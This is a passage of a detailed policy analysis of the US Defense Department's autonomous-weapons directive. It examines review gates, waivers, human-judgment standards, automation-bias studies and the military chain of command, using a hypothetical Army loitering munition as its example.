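Two of the ten offices have changed substantially since 2023. In August 2025, the Deputy Secretary moved the chief AI office, the CDAO, under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering (CDAO, 2025). President Trump later ordered a rebrand, and the office is now the Super Intelligence Office (SIO), according to Vincent (2026) in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. Because of the move, its representative now works for one of the officials the group advises. This may bring AI expertise closer to that official, but it also makes the office a less independent adviser.

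Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational testing office reduced to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support. The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* argues that the Pentagon will have to rely on biased sources that have approved half-finished weapons before. That is a critic's forecast, but an office of 45 people will have less time to examine the Army's test data.

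### Three signatures at each gate

The under secretary for policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs must approve the munition before formal development and again before fielding. The third approver is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first stage and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second.

Since all three must approve, each has a veto. The directive sets no deadline for a decision and no procedure for settling a disagreement. If the review does not end in approval, the flow chart leads to the instruction "Do not develop or field the system". An official can therefore also stop the munition by never answering.

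The veto gives the Army a reason to satisfy the most doubtful of the three officials. It is a weaker safeguard when the department's leaders badly want a weapon, because the under secretaries work for the Secretary of Defense. Emil Michael, who heads research and engineering, testified to the House Armed Services Committee that his mandate is to ensure that the military "invests in, develops and deploys the right technologies" (Michael, 2026). That job should equip him to judge the munition's software, but it also gives him reasons to want it to succeed.

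Approval for development does not guarantee approval for fielding, so the Army could spend years on the munition and still not be allowed to field it. If the policy under secretary and the Vice Chairman are still in their posts at the fielding review, they can compare the finished munition with the design they approved. The acquisition under secretary signs for the first time at this review.

Approval also does not provide money or authorize a purchase. The Congressional Research Service describes the senior review as a secondary review on top of the standard weapons review process. Even with all three signatures, the munition has to go through the ordinary acquisition system.

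### What the officials must verify

The Department of Defense's 2012 text listed five matters for the officials to check before development and six before fielding. The 2023 text lists seven at each stage. It adds the AI principles to both lists and risk to non-targets to the development list only.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design gives commanders and operators what they need to exercise appropriate judgment in the planned use | Demonstrations show that they can do so; training and doctrine are adequate and in use; controls and displays are clear |
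| Time and area | The design keeps engagements within intended limits, or ends them or asks an operator for input | No separate item |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and planned use take account of it | No separate item |
| Failure and tampering | The design addresses and minimizes failures | Protections are in place, along with monitoring for new causes of failure |
| Testing | Plans are in place | Tests assess performance in realistic conditions and show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
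| AI principles | Plans are in place to follow them | Deployment and use will be consistent with them |
| Law | Preliminary legal review is complete | Legal review is complete |

Horowitz calls this a "simple checklist, based on rules that already exist". That fairly describes the legal review and much of the testing, which any new weapon needs. But words such as "appropriate" and "sufficient" require the officials to decide how much human judgment and how much testing are enough for this munition. The directive does not specify the evidence they must see, so the examples below are what a careful reviewer might ask for.

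**Human judgment.** Before development, the Army would need to show who decides to launch, what that person knows at the time, and which limits they can set. Drafts of the control screens and a written plan for using the munition would help. Scharre points out that the 2023 text ties this item to the weapon's planned use, so the officials should assess the hardware and its planned use together. The meaning of an "appropriate" level of judgment is a separate question.

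Before fielding, the Army would need results from trials with ordinary soldiers using the finished controls. The trials would need to show whether the soldiers could tell which types of launcher the munition was searching for, knew when it was likely to make mistakes, and refused to launch when the search area was unsuitable. Three of the seven fielding items concern how people understand and use the weapon. One requires that operators and commanders already use the training and doctrine, so a manual that nobody has practiced with would not be enough.

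**Limits of time and area.** Jamming may prevent the munition from requesting operator input, so the design has to include a way to end an engagement without it. If the enemy also jams satellite navigation, the munition may no longer be able to determine whether it is inside the search area. The Army would need to show how large the position error could become, at what point the munition would disarm itself, and where it would come down.

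**Risk to non-targets.** A crane truck might look like a launcher from above, or an ambulance might stop beside a real one. The Army would need to estimate how often the software mistakes other vehicles for launchers and how far the warhead's blast reaches. It could also reduce the risk by limiting how it plans to use the weapon, for example by forbidding launches over towns. Scharre considers this item an important addition, since much of the concern about autonomous weapons is that they will attack the wrong thing. The directive requires the design to account for the risk in a way that is "consistent with commander and operator intent", but it sets no maximum error rate.

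The review before fielding has no separate item for limits on time and area or for risk to non-targets. This may not matter much for the Army's munition, because officials have already examined both in the design, and the directive's general policy requires tests to provide sufficient confidence that the munition stays within its time and area limits.

The gap matters more if the Army buys a finished munition that a company developed with its own money. The directive requires both reviews for a weapon that is "to be developed and then fielded by DoD", which suggests that a finished product might need only the fielding review. Officials would then have no specific instruction to verify either of the two items. They could still ask about both, but repeating them in the fielding list would be safer.

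**Failure and tampering.** An enemy might send the munition false navigation signals, hack the computer that loads its software, or capture one and study it. Before development, the Army would need a design that addresses these threats. Before fielding, the protections would have to be built into the munition, and the Army would have to have a way to spot later changes that could cause failures. For example, if the enemy starts covering launchers with a new kind of netting, the Army should notice that the software recognizes fewer launchers. That may be hard, because each munition destroys itself in an attack and may be unable to transmit anything beforehand.

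The directive requires verification that the munition meets its specification, validation that it does the job users need, and trials in realistic conditions. The officials review the plans for this work before development and the results before fielding. The tests must include repeated attempts to attack the munition's software and an analysis of unexpected behavior. These requirements apply even if the program is too small for the operational testing office to oversee.

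The amount of testing depends on the harm a mistake could cause, but the directive sets no pass mark. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing the creation of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Scharre expects this work to help determine how safe an autonomous weapon needs to be.

The answer also depends on where the Army plans to use the munition. Horowitz's rule of thumb is that autonomous weapons are easier to use well on a "cleaner" battlefield. He thinks it would be easier to prove that software can accurately target ships or aircraft than individual people. By the same reasoning, the Army could more easily justify using the munition against launchers in an empty desert than in a city.

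The tests must also show that engineers can reprogram the munition fast enough for "timely" correction of bad behavior. To demonstrate this, the Army could introduce a fault, have engineers correct and reload the software, and then test the munition again. The directive does not specify whether "timely" means hours or weeks.

**AI principles.** The Army would need to keep records of the images it used to train the software and name the people responsible for it. The hardest principle for this munition to meet is "governable", because nobody can switch off a munition that has lost its link. The Army could argue that the automatic time and area limits serve the same purpose. Those limits would stop a munition that strays outside the permitted area, but not one that mistakes a crane for a launcher within it. Horowitz's example of an acceptable missile that nobody can call back suggests that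 officials need not reject the munition for lacking a recall button, but they would have to decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

**Legal review.** At the development gate, a preliminary legal review is enough because the design may still change. Before fielding, lawyers must complete a review of the munition under domestic and international law, particularly the law of war. Horowitz writes that a weapon that could not be used lawfully would fail at this stage. A commander could still break the law of war with a weapon that passed, for example by sending the munition into a crowded town.

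The review before fielding relies mostly on demonstrated results, while the review before development relies on designs and plans. The AI requirement is a partial exception because, even before fielding, officials have to verify that the munition's use "will be consistent" with the principles, which is partly a prediction about how people will behave.

### When a modified weapon needs a new review

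The Army needs a new review if changes to the munition's algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures are substantial enough to put it outside what the officials approved.

A modified munition that fails this test must go through both gates again, even if only the software changed. Correcting the battery display would not require this. Adding fuel trucks to the target list probably would, and so would using the munition in cities if it was approved for deserts. An enemy could also trigger a new review, for instance by deploying convincing decoys that the original review had not considered. The directive is less clear about that case because the munition itself has not changed, and the text refers to "modified versions" and "variants".

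Retraining the software is the hardest case. If engineers add 10,000 new training images of the same three launchers, the targets and mission stay the same, but the algorithm may make different mistakes. Whether this counts as a substantial change depends partly on how the officials worded the original approval. The retrained version could fall outside an approval for one fixed version of the software, but it could be covered if the officials approved retraining on those launchers, provided that each version passed certain tests.

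The Army would be wise to ask for the broader kind of approval at the start. The directive requires a munition that engineers can reprogram quickly, but that would be hard to do if every retraining needed two rounds of signatures from three officials. An approval that was too broad, however, would let the munition change a great deal without senior review.

The directive does not say who decides whether a change is substantial. In practice the Army makes the initial decision, as it does when a weapon is first classified, and it has an interest in avoiding delay. The under secretary of defense for policy could issue guidance that sets clearer limits or requires the services to report major software updates.

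Changes can require new tests without requiring a new senior review. If engineers let the munition land, wait and resume its search later, waiting on the ground would be a new "operating state", and the operational testing office could order tests of how the munition behaves in it. Engineers would also have to revise the state transition matrix, which sets out how the system can move between states, such as from waiting to searching to attacking. That revision could require testers to examine the whole system again. In this case, the Army would probably need a new senior review too, because both the algorithms and the mission would have changed.

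A semi-autonomous munition already approved through ordinary channels would also need senior review if it later gained a mode for finding its own targets, unless an exemption applied.

### Recording an exemption

Suppose the Army also makes a version with no autonomous mode, which attacks a launcher only after an operator has picked that particular one. This version is exempt from senior review, but the program should record why. Because the record is due at both stages, the program has to reconsider the version's classification once the design is finished.

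The directive creates this duty indirectly, by making the under secretary for acquisition responsible for putting the requirement into the Pentagon's acquisition guidance, whichever purchasing route a program uses. Scharre thinks the new step will help stop weapons from escaping review.

Recording the classification should help, but the directive does not say who must sign the record, what evidence it needs, or whether anyone outside the program has to read it. A program manager could wrongly classify a munition as semi-autonomous and still complete the record correctly in every other respect. Sending a copy to the working group would give people with no stake in the program a chance to notice the error.

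The duty to document also covers only the four exemptions. It does not expressly apply when a program skips a new review because it considers a modification too small to matter. Under the directive, the Army could therefore have to document why its operator-controlled munition is exempt, but not why a retrained autonomous munition still falls within an old approval. Other acquisition rules may require some record of the software change itself.

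### The waiver for "urgent military need"

Paragraph 4.2 allows the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", such as when a war begins while the munition is still in testing and commanders want it immediately. Steve Feinberg holds that post, according to the Department of War's *Deputy Secretary of War Directs Actions to Foster One Strong Industrial Base*. The under secretaries for policy, for research and engineering, and for acquisition and sustainment can each request the waiver, as can the Vice Chairman.

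Requesting a waiver is therefore easier than obtaining approval. If the policy under secretary refused to approve the munition, the Vice Chairman could ask Feinberg to waive the review, and the policy under secretary could not veto the request. Feinberg could still refuse, but if he agreed, one official's request and Feinberg's decision would replace three approvals. The waiver can cover either gate or both, according to Breaking Defense.

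The directive does not define "urgent military need". A shortage of munitions in an active war would be a strong case, but an official could also argue that a rival's progress made a new weapon urgent in peacetime. The paragraph does not require the Deputy Secretary to explain the decision in writing, tell Congress, put a time limit on the waiver or review the weapon afterward. Human Rights Watch counts the waiver among the directive's significant loopholes, and Scharre calls it an "escape clause" from the approval process.

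The waiver covers the requirements of Section 4 and paragraph 1.2.c, so the three approvals are not needed and the officials do not have to verify the items on their lists. On its face, it leaves in place the policy in paragraph 1.2.a that weapons must allow appropriate levels of human judgment, as well as the testing rules in Section 3. The separate duty to conduct a legal review also remains. The Army would still have to test the munition and train its operators.

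Paragraph 4.2 does not require testing to be finished before officials can waive the review. Feinberg could grant a waiver while the tests were still under way, and Section 3 would still require the Army to complete them. The International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School is therefore wrong to describe testing as one of the requirements for a waiver.

If the Pentagon waived the senior review, the three officials would no longer have to check whether the Army had done enough testing or given operators enough control. Testers, lawyers and commanders would keep their own duties, but they might be working to a wartime schedule. The Pentagon could reduce this risk and still act quickly by making each waiver expire after a few months unless the munition had passed the full review.

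## What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The directive's central rule, that weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", applies whether or not a weapon needs senior review. The January 2023 text does not define the phrase. The fullest official explanation is the United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, held in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The paper discusses the 2012 version of the directive, but both versions use the same phrase, and the Congressional Research Service was still using the paper to explain the phrase in March 2026.

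### Why the appropriate level varies

According to the 2018 paper, no single level of human judgment suits every situation. The right level depends on the weapon, the kind of warfare and the setting, and it can differ between functions of the same weapon. For the Phalanx gun, less human involvement may be better, because a computer hits incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a gunner could. Such cases will become more common, according to the paper, as engineers improve autonomous functions. The level of human involvement that counts as appropriate can therefore fall over time without any change to the directive.

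The paper also distinguishes judgment from control. An operator who controls every part of a weapon but presses a button by reflex whenever it recommends a strike is exercising "little, if any, judgment". Automation can improve judgment by taking over routine tasks, which leaves the operator more time to understand the situation. A machine can also serve human intentions by taking control away, as in the paper's example of an Air Force system that steers an aircraft out of an imminent collision with the ground and then returns control to the pilot. That case is easy because no pilot wants to hit the ground, but whether to attack a particular vehicle is a much more open question, and a machine cannot assume the answer.

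People can also exercise judgment in advance instead of at each shot. The Congressional Research Service describes it as human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. Horowitz takes it to mean an informed human decision before the use of force. He finds two such decisions when a ship uses the Phalanx in automatic mode. A commander authorizes using the gun to protect the ship, and a sailor switches it to automatic, after which nobody judges each incoming missile.

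Horowitz's harder example is a future version of the Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly alongside a piloted one. The current plan keeps a human pilot in charge of the use of force, but he imagines a commander sending a later model into a war zone to find and shoot down enemy bombers. In his view, the commander would exercise the required human judgment by sending the aircraft on that mission, even if it fired several missiles at bombers nobody had seen when it took off. He expects an autonomous tank to need much closer oversight and a narrower mission because it would meet a greater variety of targets and circumstances. On this view, a commander can decide further in advance when it is easier to foresee what the weapon will encounter.

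The United States' *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020), a later submission to the same talks, comes closest to listing what an informed decision involves. It covers weapons that may strike targets the operator did not know about when activating them. Before using one, a commander should consider all the available information on:

- the civilians likely to be in the area while the weapon is operating
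- how well the weapon picks out military targets
- the danger to civilians when it strikes one
- how many military targets the area contains
- how well precautions, such as warnings or self-destruct mechanisms, would work

These factors come from the American interpretation of the law of war, which limits expected civilian harm in relation to military advantage. The directive does not list them, but it requires commanders to follow the law of war.

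### Where the directive gives the phrase content

The directive is more specific about the conditions that make judgment possible. It requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, for example because they show which actions the operator has to perform and which the weapon will perform. An operator who thinks a weapon is waiting for approval when it is actually in automatic mode cannot exercise judgment. The weapon must also display its status and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

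The military services must certify that operators have learned to exercise appropriate judgment with the particular weapon. Training and doctrine must help commanders understand what the weapon can and cannot do, but the directive does not require anyone to certify that they understand this. This is a weakness if the commander makes the only human decision, as in Horowitz's example of the uncrewed jet.

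Limits on time and area keep a weapon from acting long after a decision or far from the place the decision covered. The 2018 paper gives the example of a ceasefire that begins after a commander has authorized an attack. Striking the authorized target could then be an "unintended engagement", because the facts behind the decision have changed. If a weapon cannot finish an engagement within its limits, it must stop or ask an operator for more input before continuing.

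The human-judgment rule applies to a weapon's design, which must *allow* people to exercise judgment. A well-designed weapon would still meet the rule if a commander used it thoughtlessly. Paragraph 1.2.b separately requires anyone who authorizes, directs or operates such a weapon to use "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement.

### "Meaningful human control"

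Many governments and campaigners prefer a different standard, "meaningful human control", which also has no single agreed definition. The international campaign Stop Killer Robots (2018) applied it to the "critical functions" of identifying, selecting and applying force to targets. Human Rights Watch prefers the word "control" because it covers both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) sets out several levels of control, drawing on research into how people supervise machines.

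The directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the standard of "meaningful human control" have much in common. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (March 2026) describes users' working understanding of a weapon as a key component of meaningful human control, and the directive's training rules are also meant to provide that understanding. The standards differ mainly in what happens when human involvement is insufficient. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) calls for an explicit ban on weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control. The directive contains no ban and leaves officials to decide whether a weapon allows enough judgment.

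Negotiators have tried to combine human judgment and human control. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), the draft from the UN expert group on these weapons, uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Human Rights Watch could accept that wording, since it considers the obligation more important than the name. At the March 2026 session, the United States refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to WILPF, the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. Many delegations thought that phrase too weak to protect civilians. Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* describes the American refusal to accept fixed thresholds as long-standing.

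The United States objects that control is only a means of using force lawfully and as intended. Its 2018 paper points out that existing treaties on the conduct of war do not set general standards for how people control weapons. It also argues that guided weapons have given armies more control over the use of force, even though the operator does less by hand. This argument is persuasive against a rule that requires manual control of every weapon, but weaker against the 2025 draft, which already allows control to vary with the context.

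### One engagement under both standards

Suppose the Army has approved the loitering munition that searches for enemy air-defense launchers, and a commander believes two launchers are hiding in a 10-by-10-kilometer area. An operator programs the munition to search that area for up to 40 minutes, the commander approves the launch, and jamming then cuts the radio link. After 25 minutes the munition matches a vehicle to its library and dives, although nobody has seen the vehicle or can call off the attack.

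Under the directive, the commander and operator exercised human judgment when they chose the area, the time limit and the type of target. Using the munition can be acceptable if both understood how it behaves, if testing showed that it works reliably in such terrain, and if it reliably disarms itself at its limits. The lost link does not count against its use, because the munition was designed to work without one.

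The quality of the decision depends heavily on what else is in the square. Say the software mistakes one civilian truck in 100 for a launcher. If the munition could pass over 200 trucks, it would produce two false matches on average, as many as there are real launchers. With five trucks, it would produce an average of 0.05. A commander who knew these numbers would have good reason to refuse to launch in the first case and to launch in the second. The directive calls for appropriate care and compliance with the law of war, but it sets no error rate at which the commander must refuse.

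A strict version of meaningful human control would rule out both launches, even in an empty landscape, because nobody selected the vehicle or could stop the attack, so no person controlled the critical functions. A more flexible version, closer to the UN draft, might allow the launch among five trucks, because the area is small, the time is short and the effects are fairly predictable, but it would probably forbid the launch among 200.

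The directive and the flexible version could therefore lead a careful commander to the same decision. The directive conflicts most sharply with the strict version over jamming. The Pentagon sees a broken link as a reason to have autonomous weapons, but anyone who insists that a person confirm each target would take it as a reason not to launch. The disagreement would widen if the munition targeted soldiers, since Human Rights Watch would ban it regardless of its limits on time and area.

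### Whether a weapon can fail an undefined standard

Critics argue that "appropriate" is too vague to constrain anyone. *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment* (Klare, 2023) notes that the Pentagon left "appropriate levels of human judgment" undefined in 2012 and again in 2023, while senior officials used the phrase to assure the public that the United States was not building "killer robots". Human Rights Watch adds that the directive does not make clear who determines the appropriate level.

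The directive partly answers the second objection. The three signatories decide how much judgment is enough for weapons in senior review, and the military services are responsible for the design of exempt weapons. But this leaves the decision to the organizations that want or approve the weapon, and the directive does not require them to publish their reasons.

Horowitz and the US government reply that a fixed standard would not fit many weapons. Requiring a person to approve every shot would forbid the Phalanx's automatic mode. Horowitz also objects that "meaningful human control" implies more supervision than many guided weapons receive. This objection applies even more to unguided weapons, since nobody supervises an artillery shell after it leaves the gun. The 2018 paper adds that technology could soon make any detailed standard obsolete.

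CNA (2018), an American research organization, recommended that the UN talks focus less on the process of human control and more on the outcome, meaning fewer inadvertent engagements. Outcomes are easier to compare across very different weapons. But a low error rate in trials may not hold in a new war, and some critics object to a machine choosing which people to kill, however rarely it errs.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the law should set a minimum level of human involvement in lethal decisions. A Senate proposal would also elaborate on the directive's phrase. A legal minimum would answer the complaint about vagueness, but it would need an exception for fast missile defense. Congress would also have to decide whether launching a weapon toward unseen targets met the minimum.

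The critics are right about the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but less so about the rules that support it. A weapon clearly fails these rules if its operators cannot tell which mode it is in, or if it keeps searching after its time limit. There is no comparable test for whether a commander who makes a single decision before a six-hour search has exercised enough judgment.

The Pentagon could set a testable standard for "appropriate levels of human judgment" without setting one level of judgment for all weapons. Each program could state in advance who must make which decisions, what those people need to know, and what test result would count as failure. The directive already tells the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to work with the department's AI office on "concrete, testable requirements" for the AI ethical principles, the first of which requires personnel to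 exercise appropriate judgment and care.

### The Patriot accidents of 2003

The value of a human decision also depends on whether people notice when a machine is wrong. **Automation bias** is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. The opposite mistake, **algorithm aversion**, is rejecting a machine's advice despite good reason to trust it.

In 2003, US Patriot missile batteries were involved in two accidents that killed three people. One of the accidents involved a British Tornado jet. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) traces the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the system that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. It describes a series of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid. The units' established practice of relying on the automated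 settings by default made matters worse.

The United States drew a narrower lesson in its 2018 paper, which said that studies of such accidents often pointed to operator error and that better training and closer adherence to procedures could prevent them. Training would probably help, but following procedure is a poor remedy when the usual practice is to trust the machine. The accidents show that a person who is present and able to intervene may add little protection if the organization has taught that person to expect the machine to be right. Two accidents cannot show how often this happens, but they are an awkward precedent for the directive, which exempts supervised defenses of this kind from senior review.

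People can also make the mistake of rejecting a machine's correct output. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

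### What experiments show about approving a machine's advice

Horowitz and Kahn tested automation bias on 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received advice attributed to an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as well tested or still in testing.

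People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with somewhat more background and fell to 16% among those with the most. The researchers conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it and that more knowledge makes them more discerning.

The experiment is weaker evidence about soldiers than its size suggests. Changing an answer was not always a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, and guessing would have produced about 2.5. Someone who is nearly guessing may have good reason to take advice. The results suggest that operators' background knowledge affects how they use a machine's proposals, which supports the directive's emphasis on training.

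The 2026 study by Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison covered the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
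| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Trials in which people switched to wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Trials coded as rejecting correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely to make an error by following the AI. They also paid more attention to evidence of reliability, changing their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, but the study cannot separate its effect from other differences between the groups.

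The figures for rejected advice are harder to interpret. The comparison covers 516 cadet trials, about the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which a cadet's first answer already agreed with the AI and there was nothing to change. The researchers also acknowledge that cadets may have kept an answer because they were confident in it, not because they distrusted the machine. The evidence that cadets resisted bad advice is stronger than the evidence that they ignored good advice.

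Even an 8.3% chance of following bad advice could matter in war, where the rate could be higher than in the experiment. The experimental advice was wrong about half the time, and Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy. An operator who has seen a machine give 500 good recommendations may check the next one less carefully. The cadets were also identifying pictures in a survey, with no lives at stake.

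*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, comes closer to real targeting decisions. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a military AI targeting aid and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Shereshevsky writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI. More detailed information eliminated this gap, and the team found no automation bias.

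This is the best available evidence against the assumption that military personnel will approve whatever a machine proposes. But a lower approval rate does not show that people can tell good proposals from bad ones. Participants might have been too cautious about the AI, or too trusting of the human officers. Shereshevsky also cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations. In separate experiments, the Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-enabled decision support systems improve ethical choices* found that AI advice made no detectable difference to decisions. Participants apparently trusted what they could see for themselves, but an officer approving a distant strike can often see only what the system displays.

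Evidence from real operations is disputed. *Black Box Warfare* relays reports that many Israeli operators in Gaza approved suggestions from Lavender, an AI targeting system, in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such haste are likely wrong. They attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders were willing to accept. If they are right, the most important human judgment was the commanders' decision about how much error to accept, made before any operator looked at a target.

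The number of targets proposed for review may matter as much as anyone's attitude to AI. Shereshevsky contrasts a human-led process that identifies 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that could generate 50 in a day. One officer would need more than eight hours to spend ten minutes on each of the 50. Kahn and colleagues report that an American unit of 20 people using the Maven system matched the targeting performance of a 2003 operation with more than 2,000 support staff. The smaller unit is much more efficient, but it has far fewer people to notice an error. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini argue in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* that meaningful human control should extend to such targeting aids, because time pressure and opaque software can sideline the person who formally decides.

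The Pentagon could measure this problem before fielding a weapon or targeting aid. Testers could mix wrong recommendations with correct ones, present them at the pace expected in combat, and count how many wrong ones operators approve and how many correct ones they reject. The wrong recommendations should be rare, because operators are most likely to stop checking when the machine is nearly always right.

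## Who may order an autonomous weapon to be used

Every attack with an autonomous weapon requires two approvals. Officials approve the type of weapon, through the senior review unless an exemption applies, and commanders approve each use. If the Army's loitering munition passes its senior review for attacks on air-defense launchers in deserts, the Army may supply it to combat units, but nobody may launch one until a commander with authority over that attack orders it.

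### From the President to the operator

Section 162 of Title 10 of the US Code sets the top of the operational chain of command. According to a Congressional Research Service primer on military command, it runs from the President to the Secretary of Defense and then to the combatant commanders. The President can direct a different chain. The military departments are not part of this chain. They train and equip forces and, under section 162, assign them to combatant commands as the Secretary of Defense directs.

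The people who develop and approve an autonomous weapon have no power, in those jobs, to order an attack with it. The Secretary of the Army can buy a loitering munition, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs can block it in the senior review, but neither can order its use in combat. The Chairman, the highest-ranking US officer, advises the President and may pass on orders but does not command forces.

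Section 164 lets combatant commanders direct the forces assigned to them in "all aspects of military operations" and set the chain of command below them, unless the President or the Secretary directs otherwise. These sections do not specify who may fire which weapon. Commanders settle that through rules of engagement, which state when, where and against whom units may use force, and through orders that delegate the authority to engage.

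For the loitering munition, the President might order a campaign, and the Secretary would pass the order to the combatant commander. The combatant commander might delegate approval of attacks on launchers in open desert to brigade commanders but require a general to approve any attack within five kilometers of a town. A brigade commander could then approve one launch, and an operator would enter the search area and a 40-minute limit. If part of that area were within five kilometers of a town, a general would have to approve the launch, even though the weapon and the target are the same.

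President Trump described a much shorter chain in April 2026, when he told *Time* magazine that using lethal force is "a decision that a president has to make" (quoted in Good Morning America, 2026). A president can reserve the decision on a particular strike but could not personally approve every attack in a campaign as fast as the one against Iran, so in practice a president decides how much of this authority to delegate.

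The Pentagon may also add a new commander to the chain of command. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the fall of 2026, and a memo issued two months later set near-term deadlines for it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Its commander could order attacks if it becomes a combatant command with its own forces. If it only develops weapons and trains units, the existing combatant commanders would keep that authority.

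### The duty to refuse an unlawful order

US military law requires service members to obey lawful orders, and a lawful order must come from someone with the authority to give it. The law presumes that an order is lawful, so anyone who disobeys takes a risk. But the presumption does not cover an obviously criminal order. Obedience is not a defense if the service member knew the order was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense would have known. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual requires service members to refuse clearly illegal orders to violate the law of war.

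This duty covers obvious crimes, such as an order to shoot prisoners, but it is a weak safeguard in doubtful cases. The operator of the loitering munition may not know how many civilians the commander's staff expects in the search area, and so cannot judge whether the likely harm is excessive. The operator also cannot object that the brigade commander lacks authority without knowing that a general has reserved the authority to approve attacks near towns.

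### What the directive asks of commanders and operators

The January 2023 text does not mention refusing orders. The closest provision is paragraph 1.2.b, which sets a general duty of careful and lawful use. In the example, that duty applies to the brigade commander who approves the launch, the staff officer who passes on the order and the soldier at the controls. The paragraph does not specify who may fill those roles, and limits the choice only by requiring people to follow the rules of engagement, which may reserve some attacks for particular commanders.

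Paragraph 2.12 requires combatant commanders to use a weapon in a way that fits its design, testing, certification, doctrine and operator training, as well as the earlier approval of its type. For example, a commander with full authority to attack launchers in a city still may not use a munition that officials approved only for deserts.

The same paragraph bans uses that are neither approved nor exempt. If a commander told operators to let a weapon like the Altius drone choose its own targets, that ban might be the only obstacle.

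A Pentagon statement to NOTUS likewise assigned responsibility for the lawful use of AI to "the human operator and the chain of command". A CNN story carried by ABC17 News reports that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the process they may use AI. Knowing who is responsible helps investigators after an unlawful attack, and the prospect of punishment may deter some officers, but neither physically stops an officer who is willing to take the risk.

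### The directive does not make weapons check their orders

The 2023 directive refers to "unauthorized parties" eight times, always as people who might interfere with a weapon, but never defines the term. It requires cybersecurity, protection against tampering, realistic testing and continued monitoring to keep them out, which are measures suited to stopping an enemy hacker or a thief.

None of them expressly requires a weapon to verify that an order was lawful or came from a person entitled to give it. The glossary's definition of an operator does not mention permission. The limits on time and area must match "commander and operator intentions", whether or not those people have the authority to attack.

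| Source of the order | Rules for people | Requirements for the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy who has broken into the control link | Operators and commanders must follow the weapon's safety and security procedures | Cybersecurity and protection against tampering |
| A soldier who takes over a launch station without permission | Military law forbids it | Probably the same protections |
| A captain with a valid login who orders an attack reserved for a general | The rules of engagement forbid it | No express requirement to check the captain's authority |
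| A general with the necessary authority who orders an obviously unlawful attack | The law of war forbids it, and subordinates must refuse | No express requirement to block the attack |

It is a stretch to call the captain an "unauthorized party" as well, because the captain is not interfering with the weapon, which works as its designers intended. The cybersecurity rules that the directive cites may well require a login, but a login only identifies who is at the controls and would not show that the captain lacks authority over this attack.

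Testing would probably miss the problem too. The directive requires testers to look for failures that could cause unintended engagements, and whether an engagement is unintended depends on what commanders or operators meant to hit. If the captain and the operator both meant to hit the target, the weapon has worked correctly. The general might reasonably call the attack unintended, but testers couldn't tell that from the weapon's behavior.

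The omission is understandable, since the drafters were trying to prevent malfunctions and most ordinary weapons do not check orders either. A rifle fires for whoever pulls the trigger. Armed forces have relied on people to question a bad order before carrying it out.

### Fewer people who can say no

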